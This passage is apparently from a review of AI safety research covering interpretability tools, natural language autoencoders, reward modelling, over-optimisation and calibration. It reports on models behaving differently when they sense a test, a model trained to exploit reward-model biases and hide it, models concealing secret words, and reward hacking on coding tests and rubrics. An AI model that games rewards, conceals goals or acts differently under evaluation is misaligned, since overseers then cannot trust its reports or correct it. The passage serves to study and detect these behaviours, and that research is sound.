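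Some of the failures may also come from an oversimplified idea of features, not from reverse-engineering itself. A standard sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction that is either off or on to some degree. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied a counting task in terms of manifolds, which are curved lines and surfaces in activation space. A dictionary of single directions could represent such a curve only by breaking it into many pieces. Bricken and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that this might be one reason features kept splitting as their dictionaries grew.

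Work in 2026 has mostly extended these methods to other models and made them easier to use. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that take both pictures and text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts them to an image generator, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs. Sparse autoencoders also remain in use, for instance in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026). This work is an accumulation of additions to the earlier breakthrough, and it has not yet brought complete understanding of a large model noticeably closer.

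### What would count as success

How complete a dictionary of features must be depends on its use. An incomplete one can be enough to show that a model has a particular hidden goal, because that requires finding only the relevant features. Ruling out hidden goals would require confidence that the dictionary has missed nothing important. Researchers originally hoped that reverse-engineering would rule out deception in this way, but a method that misses 40% of London's boroughs is far from able to do so.

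Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a good dictionary. People should be able to describe when each feature is active, its effects should fit that description, and the features together should explain a large part of what the layer does. Their dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. But these figures measure how well all the features together reconstruct the layer, including those that nobody understands.

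They also proposed a stricter test, in which a second language model would read only the written description of each feature and predict how active the feature should be on new text. Researchers would then replace the network's real activations with these predictions and see how well it still worked. In 2023, doing this for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 word fragments would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000. If the network kept most of its ability, that would show that the written descriptions had captured its computation.

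## Interpretability by describing activations in words

In May 2026 another team at Anthropic built a training method similar to the test Bricken and colleagues had proposed. One language model describes an activation in ordinary English, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. The team calls the pair a natural language autoencoder. Anyone can read its descriptions, whereas someone has to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features.

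### Reading and steering single directions

The simplest way to interpret an activation is with a linear probe, a method that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces to Alain and Bengio. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's values. Researchers fit the weights to labelled activations so that the sum separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless text, which means each probe detects only the distinction it was trained on.

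The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. A language model normally chooses its next word by rescaling its last activation and multiplying it by a matrix W, which gives a score to every word fragment it knows. The logit lens does the same to an activation h from an earlier layer and lists the fragments with the highest scores:

top k scores in W · norm(h)

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the top 30. Such a list can hint at where a computation is heading, but thirty separate fragments can't express something like "this user's first language is probably Russian".

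Steering changes what a model does by using a direction, which researchers can find by running two contrasting prompts and subtracting one activation from the other. In 2025 steering exposed a weakness in Anthropic's own safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 scenarios that tempted it to, for example by offering a chance to delete incriminating files. But in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that examined Claude, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

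Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting directions associated with testing from its activations. One such direction was the difference between a prompt about an assistant "undergoing testing" and one about an ordinary conversation. Misaligned actions rose from 0% to a maximum of 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features left the rate at zero. Most of the test-related directions gave rates between 0% and 5%, so the maximum reflects only the most effective directions and doesn't estimate how the model behaves in real use. The rate rose by only a few percentage points in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even the highest rate was below the 11% measured for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the newer model had probably improved, though by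 less than its original score suggested.

This work corrected a measurement using existing tools. Some of the directions came from a sparse autoencoder, including one for fake or suspicious content that had particularly notable effects in longer audits.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A language model can describe an activation that researchers insert into the model's input in place of a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* dates two early versions of this method to 2024. Patchscopes put an activation into a prompt that asked for an explanation, and LatentQA trained a second model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

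In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a wider range of tasks. The oracles answered questions about hidden instructions, did yes-or-no classification and predicted the words around an activation, and each added kind of data improved the results. They could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when it appeared nowhere in the text and the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Unlike a probe, which needs labels for each new question, an oracle can be asked any question in plain English.

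Activation oracles often give poor answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found the answers vague, and confidently wrong when testers pushed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle infers the nearby text and paraphrases it without reading anything deeper from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant improvements from better training data. Another limit is that researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know.

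### Training on the round trip

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run ordinary text through the target model, whose weights stay fixed, and record an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
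2. Put h in place of one word in a prompt that asks for a description, and give the prompt to the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model. The verbalizer writes several descriptions.
3. Give each description z to the reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from. It produces a rebuilt activation, AR(z).
4. Measure the squared distance between h and AR(z).
5. Adjust the reconstructor to shrink that distance, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that led to small distances.

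The training therefore minimises the average error

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

and the team reports success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a system that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The formula does not require the descriptions to be in English, or to be true. When the team started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even as the score rose. To give the models a warm start, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the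 reverse. After this step, the reconstructions explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and training on the round trip raised the figure to 0.6–0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its original writing style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score, so the two models had probably not developed a private code.

### What audits found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the user had mentioned anything Russian. The team checked five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and in each the new language appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and the team then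 found such examples in the training data. An oracle could have confirmed the suspicion, but only if somebody had thought to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

The team also used the method to look for cases where the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 positions from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% in real conversations. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the rate in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the results would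 look the same if the internal state only tracked how artificial a prompt looked. The percentages are also hard to take literally, because in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model said it suspected a test.

Editing the descriptions provided some causal evidence. Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

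The hardest test was an auditing game, in which an automated auditor had to find the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, which score outputs during training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

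That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor benefited from earlier research that had shown which layer held the relevant concept. The team trained the autoencoder at that layer. One trained at the usual depth picked up individual biases but not the reward models behind them. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that held the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing.

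### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. The team often found people, books and quotations in them that were not in the text. It therefore reads descriptions for themes, trusts a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring positions, and checks important findings by other means. Invented details about the text are easy to catch, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch because nobody can check them against a transcript.

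*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested whether the training penalizes false claims. The study retrained the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, once with ordinary warm-start text and once with text that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged each claim against the original passage.

| Warm-start text | Variance explained, before and after round-trip training | Claims judged true, before and after |
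|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61, 0.70 | 21%, 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.08%, 0.7% |

The version that started from false text reconstructed activations almost as well, even though nearly everything it wrote was wrong. One likely reason is that each description ends with a note on the last word fragment, which Claude almost always quoted correctly even when told to lie. A version trained on that note alone still scored 0.67. Most of the score can therefore come from a small part of the text, even if the rest is false.

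Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often than the Qwen version: 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than the Qwen version. The two groups used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the wide gap suggests that variance explained is a bad guide to whether the claims are true. DeepMind's team stopped trusting similar reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders.

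Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can establish what a human reader will learn from a verbalizer's descriptions. If the verbalizer consistently wrote "cat" for dog and "dog" for cat, and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the reader would mistake one animal for the other.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Each description is about 500 word fragments long, so describing every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand fragments. Probes need little enough computation to run all the time. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions would lose their value if developers rewarded models for having harmless-looking ones, since a model could learn to produce such descriptions without changing its behaviour.

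### Checks from later in 2026

The reconstruction figures have held up. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports 0.71 for Anthropic's public versions on fresh text. It is much less clear whether the descriptions reveal a model's reasoning.

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) had open models answer competition mathematics problems immediately, so that any reasoning had to happen internally. Google's Gemma got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. For those 45, the verbalizer's description of Gemma's activations mentioned the answer 84% of the time but singled it out only 42% of the time, and only 16% of the descriptions resembled a chain of reasoning. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of ten invented descriptions allowed the activations to be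 reconstructed as accurately as the real description did. A verbalizer could therefore be guessing the problem and making up plausible reasoning about it. Hu and Greenblatt still consider the method one of the most promising in interpretability, and think better reconstruction might fix some of its failures.

Denamganaï asked a language model judge to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar but false ones. A score of 0% meant the judge did no better than with unrelated evidence, and 100% was perfect. The judge scored 92–100% with the full transcript, but 12% with descriptions of Qwen's activations and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma's. In a separate test, a linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The probe, an older tool, did better because somebody knew what to look for, as in comparisons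 between probes and sparse autoencoders.

Other results are more favourable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to conceal one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. Under almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This is good evidence that the method can reveal information a model holds but doesn't report, though both researchers have ties to Anthropic.

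### A 2023 proposal that worked in 2026

The central idea was older than the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a similar design, the Consistency Lens, in 2023. Slava Chalnev also independently developed nearly the same method and published it before Anthropic's paper. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* uses a principle from translation, that text translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Its method has the same main parts as Anthropic's, including a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning on the reconstruction and a penalty to keep the text coherent.

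Chalnev was much less positive. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but Chalnev thought they were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. Linear probes beat them on all six classification tasks. For sums with two-digit answers, a probe recovered the first digit every time, while the descriptions contained it about half the time. It is unclear how much of the contrast with Anthropic's results comes from scale, because Anthropic used far larger models and a tool already aimed at audits, while Chalnev trained on Qwen3-8B with a different kind of warm-start data.

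When several people reach the same design within a few years, its ingredients have usually become available to all of them. Work on activation oracles had shown how to feed an activation to a language model, earlier work had trained models to turn text into steering vectors, and reinforcement learning on language models was routine by then. The method also needs capable models at every stage, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of one, another writes the warm-start summaries, and others sift the output. A version built in 2023 would probably have produced much worse descriptions, which may be why the proposal wasn't carried out for three years.

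Natural language autoencoders meet the definition of a breakthrough because they have changed how people work, although nearly all the evidence of use comes from one company. Bazzani and Mossing describe them as common in audits before release, and Anthropic used them on Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Someone investigating an unexplained behaviour can now begin by reading candidate explanations, which no earlier tool offered without labels or a question. The size of the improvement is unknown, because there is no earlier trend to compare the variance score with and the auditing game covers only one artificial model.

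Improvement since May looks like accumulation. Bazzani and Mossing gave activations from many layers to the verbalizer, added a summary of earlier positions, and rewarded accurate claims in a short final phase of training. Rewarding accuracy throughout training had only made the descriptions vague. The combined version did better on most of their tests. They also found that every test score rose early in training, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving, so more training on the same objective won't necessarily help auditors.

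Claude Opus 4.8 guessed the writers' traits from the text alone much more accurately than Qwen3-8B did with descriptions, so the method can reveal little about Opus in these tests. Auditors of stronger models will need new tests of things those models still can't or won't report.

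## Reward modelling

The model in Anthropic's auditing game had learned to exploit biases in reward models. Developers use reward models despite these biases because most of what people want from an AI system is very hard to write as a formula.

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its weights so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The method works well when a program can compute the reward, as it can with points in a video game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward is harder to specify. Nobody knows how to write a function of the robot's sensor readings that measures whether the table is clean. With a crude formula, the robot may score well without doing the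 job. For example, if it were rewarded for seeing no dirt, it could cover its camera.

People can usually recognise a clean table, though. In reward modelling, people compare examples of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is then trained to get high scores from that model.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

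P = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model scores one summary 2 and another 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings similarly predict results from the difference between two players' ratings.

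The scores are meaningless before training, and the reward model learns them from recorded choices. Its loss on each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first summary and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one.

The formula assumes that one score per answer can explain everybody's choices. If half the labellers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the model learns to score the two equally, just as it would if every labeller were indifferent between them.

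### The 2017 method and its forerunners

Ng and Russell had described another way round the problem in 2000, inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from demonstrations of a task. It is little help when people can't demonstrate the task, for example because the robot has many joints and a body unlike theirs. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes preference learning as a search for the same hidden reward function, using comparisons instead of demonstrations.

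Preference learning also predated 2017. Akrour and colleagues published the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, but tested it on small problems and assumed that the reward was a simple combination of hand-written features. In 2017, Christiano's team used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and showed people clips one or two seconds long. The policy kept training while people compared clips of its latest behaviour and the reward model learned from their choices.

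With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although the policy was trained without access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on one driving game but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

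The paper describes its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. As with randomised smoothing, the credited work made an earlier, weaker idea practical. It still counts as a breakthrough because later work on language models adopted its approach, though there was no earlier trend to measure the improvement against.

### Five years to a product

The first step towards products was to apply the method to language models that had already learned from large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million weights. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations of a story to the original model's 86% of the time. To stop the policy drifting into odd text that happened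 to score well, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy's probability of giving that answer, and π₀ the original model's. If β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the original model to give an answer, the penalty is 0.23.

Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the text. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some labellers may have been checking for copied sentences as a shortcut. The labellers rated the results highly, but when picking the best of four summaries, they agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

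Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by managing their labellers better. They gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement, which rose to 77% on choices between two summaries. They also collected about 64,000 comparisons and used larger models. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and for the 6.7-billion-weight models, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

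InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly anything that OpenAI's customers typed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it in three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from every pair in each ranking. Nine answers give 36 pairs.
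3. Reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO trained the policy against the reward model on 31,000 more prompts.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

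OpenAI's largest language model grew about a hundredfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. On that very rough comparison, human feedback improved models more than a year of exceptionally fast growth in size did. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022, more than five years after the backflips. The work in between was an accumulation of mainly better labelling, larger models and many adjustments to training, though its results reached the public all at once.

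### How much pretraining contributed

InstructGPT's success in 2022 depended heavily on large pretrained models. Both the policy and the reward model began as versions of GPT-3, so they could already read a request and write a fluent answer. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its feedback data was in English and very little involved code. The few tens of thousands of prompts used in fine-tuning could hardly have taught it those skills from nothing.

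However, pretraining alone did not produce a model that people liked using. They preferred a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights over GPT-3 itself. Some of the gap came from how people prompted GPT-3. When Ouyang's team gave it a carefully written prompt with examples, the rate at which people preferred InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the score difference fell from about 1.7 to 0.9, so the prompt closed nearly half the gap.

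Model size doesn't explain the progress between 2019 and 2020 very well either. The smaller of the successful 2020 summarisers had less than twice as many weights as the 2019 model that copied. Better pretraining may have helped, but better labelling probably mattered at least as much.

### Replacing the labellers, then the reward model

Collecting human labels is slow and exposes people to unpleasant material. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with a language model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The team then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle.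 The team trained a reward model on these 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than an older one trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, whereas the older assistant often just declined to answer. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the team told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request, while the older assistant's training data came from a period when labellers rewarded evasive answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which human labellers could have followed too.

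The new idea was to state the training goal in a short list that anyone can read and change. It worked because models had become good enough to apply the list. In the team's tests, larger language models identified the better answer more accurately, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion weights would match reward models trained on human labels. Anthropic later adapted the process for its jailbreak classifiers.

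The following year Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. If a policy maximises the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model π₀, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) adds up a term for every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

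r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x), which is the same for both answers to a prompt, cancels. The predicted human choices then depend only on how the policy's probabilities have changed, and ordinary training can fit these predictions directly to the comparisons. For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. With β = 0.5, the difference in reward is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 67%.

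On the summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The largest models tested had 6 billion weights. DPO was a real change of method, but its main benefit was simplicity, and the gain in quality was small. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports later experiments with a model of 8 billion weights, in which PPO with any decent reward model did about as well as DPO.

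### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, and training searches for answers that the model scores highly. Past some point, the search mostly finds answers that the model overrates. The score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimisation.

In 2017, Christiano's team found that when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. Stiennon's team later trained summarisers against one reward model to varying degrees and had people judge the results. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

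Measuring the effect properly would have taken a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, play the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those, and tracked the gold score. Their measure of distance, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far a policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score R followed simple formulas:

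best of n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both formulas, a reflects the early gains and b the damage that builds up later. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

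This was a breakthrough in measurement, and it also allowed a fair test of the remedies. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score that a policy could reach, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons made almost no difference. Contrary to hopes, the penalty for drifting from the original model did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, so it worked like stopping early. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings. Encouragingly, a policy with 6 billion weights over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

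Other remedies have also helped without removing the problem. Collecting new comparisons during training lets the reward model learn from the policy's latest ways of exploiting it, but people must keep labelling. Ziegler's labellers preferred the summariser trained this way 71% of the time. Another approach combines several reward models so that their errors partly cancel. Christiano's team did this in 2017, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation.

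Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods over-optimise, and that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Forecasts of the effect are still improving. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula that includes the amount of preference data. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A developer could use such a formula to decide how many comparisons to buy and when to stop. However, the gold scores in these studies come from models, and human judgements may fit the formula less closely.

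### Reasoning judges, rubrics and checkable answers

Developers in 2026 have several alternatives to a reward model that outputs a number. The furthest from reward modelling is the verifiable reward, where a program checks an answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. According to *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), such rule-based rewards were critical to the early reasoning models. They avoid the errors of a learned judge, but they work only where a program can check the answer, and the program sometimes rejects correct answers.

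Rubrics extend the idea to open-ended work. A rubric is a checklist. A language model judges each item, and a program combines the results into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends strongly on the judge's quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore trains the judge first. Several frontier models grade the same answers, and the judge earns reward for matching their median grade on each item.

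Generative reward models are language models that can reason about two answers in writing before naming the better one, which usually makes them more accurate on a fixed test. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether they are also better for training policies. They trained two kinds of short-story judge, one that reasoned first and one that answered immediately, and used each judge to train a policy. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard.

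The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the immediate judges did at every size, but the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points on a chess-style rating and then fell to 501, while the policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. Some half-trained reasoning judges produced better policies than fully trained ones. Larger judges generally helped, as in Gao's experiments.

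This is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. It is weaker evidence against reasoning judges, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently and the gold judge was itself an immediate one, so it may have shared quirks with the other immediate judges. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### What the benchmarks measure

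The first widely used test of reward models has the same limitation. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and counts how often the better one scores higher. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points to two faults that the benchmark rarely exposes: missing subtle errors and overrating polished answers.

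Malik's team built RewardBench 2 from mostly unseen human prompts. A reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. The table shows selected results from June 2025, including the highest average score. The Gemini and Claude models are general-purpose models used as judges.

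| Reward model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion weights | 84.1% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion weights | 73.1% | 42.5% | 62.8% | 93.3% |

The two Skywork models start from the same version of Llama, so the 11-point gain between them, which nearly doubles the odds of a correct choice, must come from better data or training. This is one of the clearer cases of progress from work aimed directly at the problem.

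Whether such gains improve the final product depends on how developers use the reward model. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-n sampling, where the reward model only ranks a fixed model's answers. In PPO training, reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model had a top score. RewardBench 2 scores are therefore best read as a minimum requirement. The benchmark remains in use, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests judges that follow written guidance.

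### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. Over-optimising a reward model is one form of it. Checkable rewards can also be hacked, because a check, like a reward model, only approximates the goal. For instance, a coding model could pass its tests by recognising them and returning the expected outputs.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) is a test environment for studying how reward hacking arises under verifiable rewards and spreads to other tasks. It cites METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, which reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. It also cites a study in which training on harmless hacks led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. If that result holds for frontier models, a model that learns to cheat on coding exercises may become less trustworthy in general.

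Models can game rubrics too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that rubric scores reward visible effort, such as rechecking a step, so a model can raise its score by showing more effort without improving its answer. Bai's team saw a similar problem in 2022, when over-trained assistants began telling people who asked about racism or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

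Other parts of the problem have improved a lot. Models follow ordinary instructions far better than GPT-3 did, and training them takes less human effort. Stiennon's project used thousands of hours of labellers' time for one task, while Bai's team needed no human labels about harm. Reward models had also become good at predicting human choices by 2022. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other (72.6%), leaving almost no room for improvement on that measure.

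There has been much less progress on keeping a reward model reliable while a policy trains hard against it. Larger models and more data postpone the decline in reliability, and developers can now predict it better, but it still appears in the 2026 experiments. The least progress has been on work that people can't judge well, which Stiennon's team named as a priority in 2020. Matching human choices doesn't help there, because a reward model that predicts labellers perfectly also learns their shortcuts, as the copied summaries of 2019 suggest. Labellers are likely to rely on shortcuts more as the work gets harder to check.

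## Calibration

People who can't check an AI system's answers can still use them more safely if they know how likely each one is to be right. A hospital, for example, could accept a classifier's confident readings of scans and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

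### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

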